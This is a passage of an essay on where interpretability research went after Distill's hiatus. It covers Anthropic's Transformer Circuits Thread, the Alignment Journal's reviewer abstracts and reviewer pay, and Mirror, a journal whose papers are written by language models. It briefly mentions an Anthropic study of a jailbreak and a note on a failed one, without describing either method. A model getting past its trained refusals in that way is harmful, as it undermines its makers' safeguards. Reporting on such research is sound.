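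JOSS also complicates the claim that journal status does little for authors. Diehl and colleagues wrote that JOSS's absence from Web of Science, a major citation index, discourages researchers in countries such as Italy, where such indexing counts toward grants and promotions. This fits the Distill editors' experience of conservative institutions, but it also suggests that some institutions respond to the right kind of formal recognition.

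### Full-time editors and a successor

One objection is that Distill needed staff. On the figures above, one full-time editor could have done all the mentoring for the first 12 papers and had most of their time left for other work. Oderinwale also called for institutional support, including grants, reusable templates and contributions from a wider community. Staff would have relieved the researchers who edited in their spare time, and might have let one person mentor an author while another decided on the paper.

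The editors did not discuss hiring staff in the hiatus post, but parts of their argument would also apply to a journal with paid staff. Money would not have made people with both scientific and design skills much easier to find, and the founders would have had to train anyone who lacked their experience. Publishing the editors' own articles would still have looked like favoritism. And if a journal did little for its authors' careers, there was less reason to raise money for it. These are reasons to doubt that staff would have solved every problem, but they don't show that a paid team would have burned out too. The new Alignment Journal, which has philanthropic funding, a software lead and a head of operations, may provide some evidence on how much staff can help.

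The editors considered handing Distill to other people but decided against it because they thought much of its value came from a "weird and idiosyncratic vision" that they wanted to protect. They preferred preserving the journal as it was to weakening it with poorer editing. This decision is slightly at odds with their worry that Distill was discouraging other projects, since a willing successor might have done well with its name and readership. They addressed this by leaving the template open for anyone to use, so that others could build something similar under another name.

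The editors planned a one-year hiatus but warned from the start that they might extend it indefinitely. They promised to complete the reviews already in progress, allowed existing threads to continue, and said they might publish occasional commentary. Distill did not reopen when the year ended in July 2022, and its submission page now describes the hiatus as indefinite.

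## How interpretability research was published afterwards

Five months after Distill stopped taking submissions, the AI company Anthropic launched the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website for its interpretability research. The researchers explain on the home page that they would previously have submitted this work to Distill, but because of the hiatus they followed David Ha's example and made a website instead. This is the clearest case of the hiatus changing where interpretability research appeared. By April 2024, Distill's two founders, Olah and Carter, were both on Anthropic's interpretability team.

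The site takes its name from Distill's Circuits thread, which it lists below its own articles. The new thread is about transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Its stated goal is to turn transformers into computer programs that a person can understand.

### Papers and lab-meeting notes

The first major paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (December 2021), analyzed very small models. Anthropic's team released it with exercises, recordings of what it called very rough informal talks, and PySvelte, a tool for connecting Python code to interactive diagrams on a web page. Distill also accepted tools and other unconventional contributions, but an editor had to approve them, whereas Anthropic could release a rough recording whenever it liked.

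Between December 2021 and April 2025 the site listed 31 articles, apart from tools and teaching materials. Many were short, and the team presented more than half as unfinished work. Twelve were "Circuits Updates", which are collections of small results, and the team labeled six others preliminary or informal notes.

In *Circuits Updates* (April 2025), Anthropic's team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's few minutes of thoughts or preliminary experiments at a lab meeting, not like a mature paper. The team makes the same request at the start of *Circuits Updates* (2024). Some of the results are early versions of work that the team expects to publish properly, and others are minor points that it will probably never write a paper about.

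In March 2025 the team published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which included a study of a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse. A month later, two researchers followed up with a note about a jailbreak that failed. Review at Distill took longer than a month, and its editors might well have rejected such a small result.

The format also suits corrections. The team's theory of transformers implied that no coordinate in the residual stream, which each layer of the network reads and adds to, should have special significance, but other work showed that some do. In March 2023 the team published a short investigation that provisionally attributed this to the way Adam, a standard training algorithm, adjusts each coordinate separately. A journal might have found the investigation too narrow and tentative, but anyone building on the theory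 needed to know about it.

The *Transformer Circuits Thread* site is still active. RSS Parrot's automated feed of its posts lists an update from June 2026 and a paper from July. According to the paper, Anthropic's AI model Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on and reason with, on top of a much larger amount of automatic processing.

### The missing editor

Anthropic's researchers gave up an independent editor for this freedom. The note about the failed jailbreak credits two editors, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson, but both belonged to the team that produced it. Colleagues may catch more mistakes than strangers because they know the methods well, but they also work for the same company and have a stake in the same research. Distill used acting editors to handle such conflicts of interest.

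A paper can include outside comments without being published in a journal. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) has comments below it from outside researchers, whom the authors invited after discussing early results with them. This resembles Distill's discussion articles, except that the authors chose the commentators. An editor could have invited a known skeptic whom the authors would rather not hear from.

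Readers are also less able to check the work. The original Circuits thread studied a public network, but several of Anthropic's best-known papers are about Claude models, which outsiders can't inspect internally. Other researchers can test the same methods on open models, but this can't confirm what Anthropic found inside Claude.

Some researchers welcome the arrangement anyway. In the discussion under *Announcing*, a post that introduced OpenAI's alignment research blog, one reader was pleased that OpenAI was following Anthropic's lead. The reader found the Google DeepMind alignment team's blog less useful because it was written more for the general public and mostly shared finished papers.

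AI safety researchers had already argued for years about work posted on internet forums, and much of that argument also applies to research that companies post themselves. Defenders of informal publishing say that a blog post gets public comments right away, while experts discuss a journal submission in private. They add that preparing a conference paper takes time away from research, and that a reviewed paper may have hardly any careful readers besides its referees. Critics reply that people can easily mistake unreviewed work for progress even though someone else has already done it, which a referee would quickly have pointed out. They also think that writing for strangers forces authors to be clearer, and that researchers in other fields overlook work that circulates within one community.

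Anthropic's major papers are widely read, so the criticism about checking is more serious for it than the one about obscurity. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new publication for research on making AI systems do what people want, described informal feedback on research, including research organizations' technical reports, as very uneven and often lacking deep expert review for all but the most popular work. If they are right, a famous paper about Claude may get plenty of scrutiny, while a minor note may get little beyond what the author's colleagues provide.

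Conventional review would not solve all of this. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two conflicting findings that a third paper later reconciled. Both were partly correct, but their experiments were too different to compare. A referee who saw only one of the two papers could easily have missed this. Lan and colleagues want the field to develop shared guidelines through "continuous collaborative reviewing", which resembles Distill's post-publication review in being open-ended. Their strongest reason is that someone deciding whether to rely on interpretability in medicine or finance has to know which claims to trust.

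### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal is a more direct attempt to bring editors back. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in the journal on October 22 that it was open for submissions. That month, its home page listed four papers under review, and researchers could volunteer there to review them. The papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. These numbers are weak evidence of how the journal will do, since submissions had only just opened.

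In their plans, the new journal's founders called the Distill post-mortem "well taken" and promised to write about its lessons. One lesson they had already drawn was to leave out interactive articles, because the modest benefit did not justify the large effort. Authors submit an ordinary PDF, and the journal plans to convert accepted papers into web pages, with staff and software doing most of the work. It may publish only PDFs at first.

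The Alignment Journal is also a poor replacement for Distill because it will reject much interpretability research without review. According to its acceptance criteria, it turns away papers that report what researchers found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. The claims should still matter if a particular model or dataset disappeared. Most of the Circuits thread would probably fail that test because it described the parts of one network, though the general claims in *Zoom In* might have had a better chance. The founders reason that most interpretability papers already have good venues. In its first announcement, the journal said it wanted to be a home for "careful, often difficult-to-evaluate foundational work".

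The two journals are closer in their approach to explanatory work. The Alignment Journal does not require strict novelty and will accept work that translates or synthesizes existing ideas, if it is correct, offers real insight and is valuable to at least some alignment researchers. An expository Distill article could meet those conditions with its interactive sliders removed.

### A review written for readers

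The journal's most unusual feature is the reviewer abstract, which it now calls a review summary. One reviewer writes one to three paragraphs to help people decide whether to read the paper, covering its weaknesses, its relation to earlier work and who would find it useful. This appears alongside the authors' abstract. The authors don't have to agree with it, but they can withdraw the paper if they can't accept the wording and nobody will change it.

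The founders tried this on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They told reviewers to describe specific weaknesses instead of calling something weak. For a theoretical paper on how general abilities appear as AI models grow, Rif A. Saurous wrote that the most surprising result was how abruptly these abilities emerge. He also warned that nothing in the paper's model learns, and that the paper does not explain why the jump happens. A reader gets both points in a minute, whereas readers of Distill's public reviews had to look for such points in a GitHub discussion. The founders had expected authors and reviewers to quarrel over the abstracts, but there was very little conflict.

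The full reviews stay private. The founders argue that public review makes authors and reviewers less honest with each other, more combative and more defensive, and that it can expose reviewers, especially junior ones, to retaliation. They also argue that public exchanges aren't much use to readers, because they include digressions into disagreements that the participants later resolve. The founders admit that confidentiality also has drawbacks, because lazy reviewers face no consequences and readers can't examine disputes for themselves.

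The founders offered no data for their claim about honesty, and Distill's experience doesn't settle it. Many of its reviewers were anonymous, and the people who debated adversarial examples in public weren't deciding whether a paper would be published. The founders' worry is more plausible for a junior researcher who has to recommend rejecting a senior colleague's paper.

As a compromise, the founders keep reviewers anonymous during the review and, by default, publish their names if the journal accepts the paper. This is nearly the reverse of Distill's policy. The founders acknowledge that a reviewer who unfairly gets a good paper rejected stays anonymous. But the journal announces papers when they go out for review, so outsiders can work out which ones it never published, which they could not do at Distill.

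### Paying reviewers

The founders planned to pay roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. They gave one possible schedule:

| Part of the payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base | $100, plus $20 per page |
| Excellent review | Base doubled |
| Early review | $100 for each week before a four-week deadline |
| Writing the reviewer abstract | $300 |

A reviewer would earn $600 for a standard review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early. An excellent review delivered two weeks early would pay $1,200, or $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the abstract. The founders thought an average of about $3,000 per paper was reasonable because they estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

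The ODYSSEY pilot was cheaper. Reviewers were to receive $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the abstract. Each paper cost about $850, based on an average of 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, plus one abstract. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slow to respond to authors after the conference. This might mean that the journal should pay reviewers for the whole conversation, or only that the conference deadline had motivated them. When the founders described the pilot, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked them what they thought of the scheme, so it doesn't show how well paid review works.

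Some government employees and foreign students can't accept payment for reviews, so the founders plan to let reviewers direct the money to a charity, which they concede is a weaker incentive. Editors might also favor their friends when they judge which reviews are excellent. If the payments do more harm than good, the founders say they will change or scrap them.

The Alignment Journal doesn't pay its editors and spends its money on other parts of the work. Distill lost time to slow reviews, but its scarcest labor was editing, and its editors described feedback and mentorship as its largest function behind the scenes. For $3,000 per paper, Distill could have paid an editor $60 an hour for 50 hours of mentoring.

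The new journal may not need to do that, because its editors have a smaller job. A senior editor usually recruits an action editor to run each review, and the founders want editors to moderate the discussion without digging into the details of the paper. They assigned the reviewer abstract to reviewers partly to reduce the editors' work. Nobody has to redesign an author's diagrams. In these respects, the job is much closer to editing for JOSS than for Distill.

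Finding reviewers could still exhaust the editors. The founders expect it to be hard work, particularly because they want experts from neighboring fields whom the editors may not know. They are building a tool that uses language models to suggest candidates, and they hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. The pooled AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund is paying for the first year, with support from others, so the journal will need more money before it is clear whether its editors can sustain the workload.

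### Blog posts and automated papers

Web articles can also get academic credit from an existing institution. ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, has run a reviewed track for blog posts since 2022. This seems like an easier way to get the credit Distill's founders wanted for web articles, because hiring committees already recognize the conference's name. The track doesn't reduce the time it takes to make an interactive article.

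Mirror, an interpretability journal, takes nearly the opposite approach to Distill. Language models conduct its research, which is about language models, and write all its papers. In a statement of aims reprinted by The Living Library, its founders say they want both people and AI systems to read it. They argue that human scientists have to save their attention for the most important and surprising findings, while AI systems can read huge numbers of papers and may benefit even from incremental or confirmatory ones. The founders hope that publishing on the open web will supply training data for future systems that do interpretability and safety research.

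Olah and Carter wanted authors to make research easier for people to read, while Mirror's founders would leave much of the reading to machines. That could help with routine results, which Distill's editors had neither the time nor the desire to polish. But the plan depends on the papers being correct, since a future system trained on thousands of small findings would learn their mistakes too.
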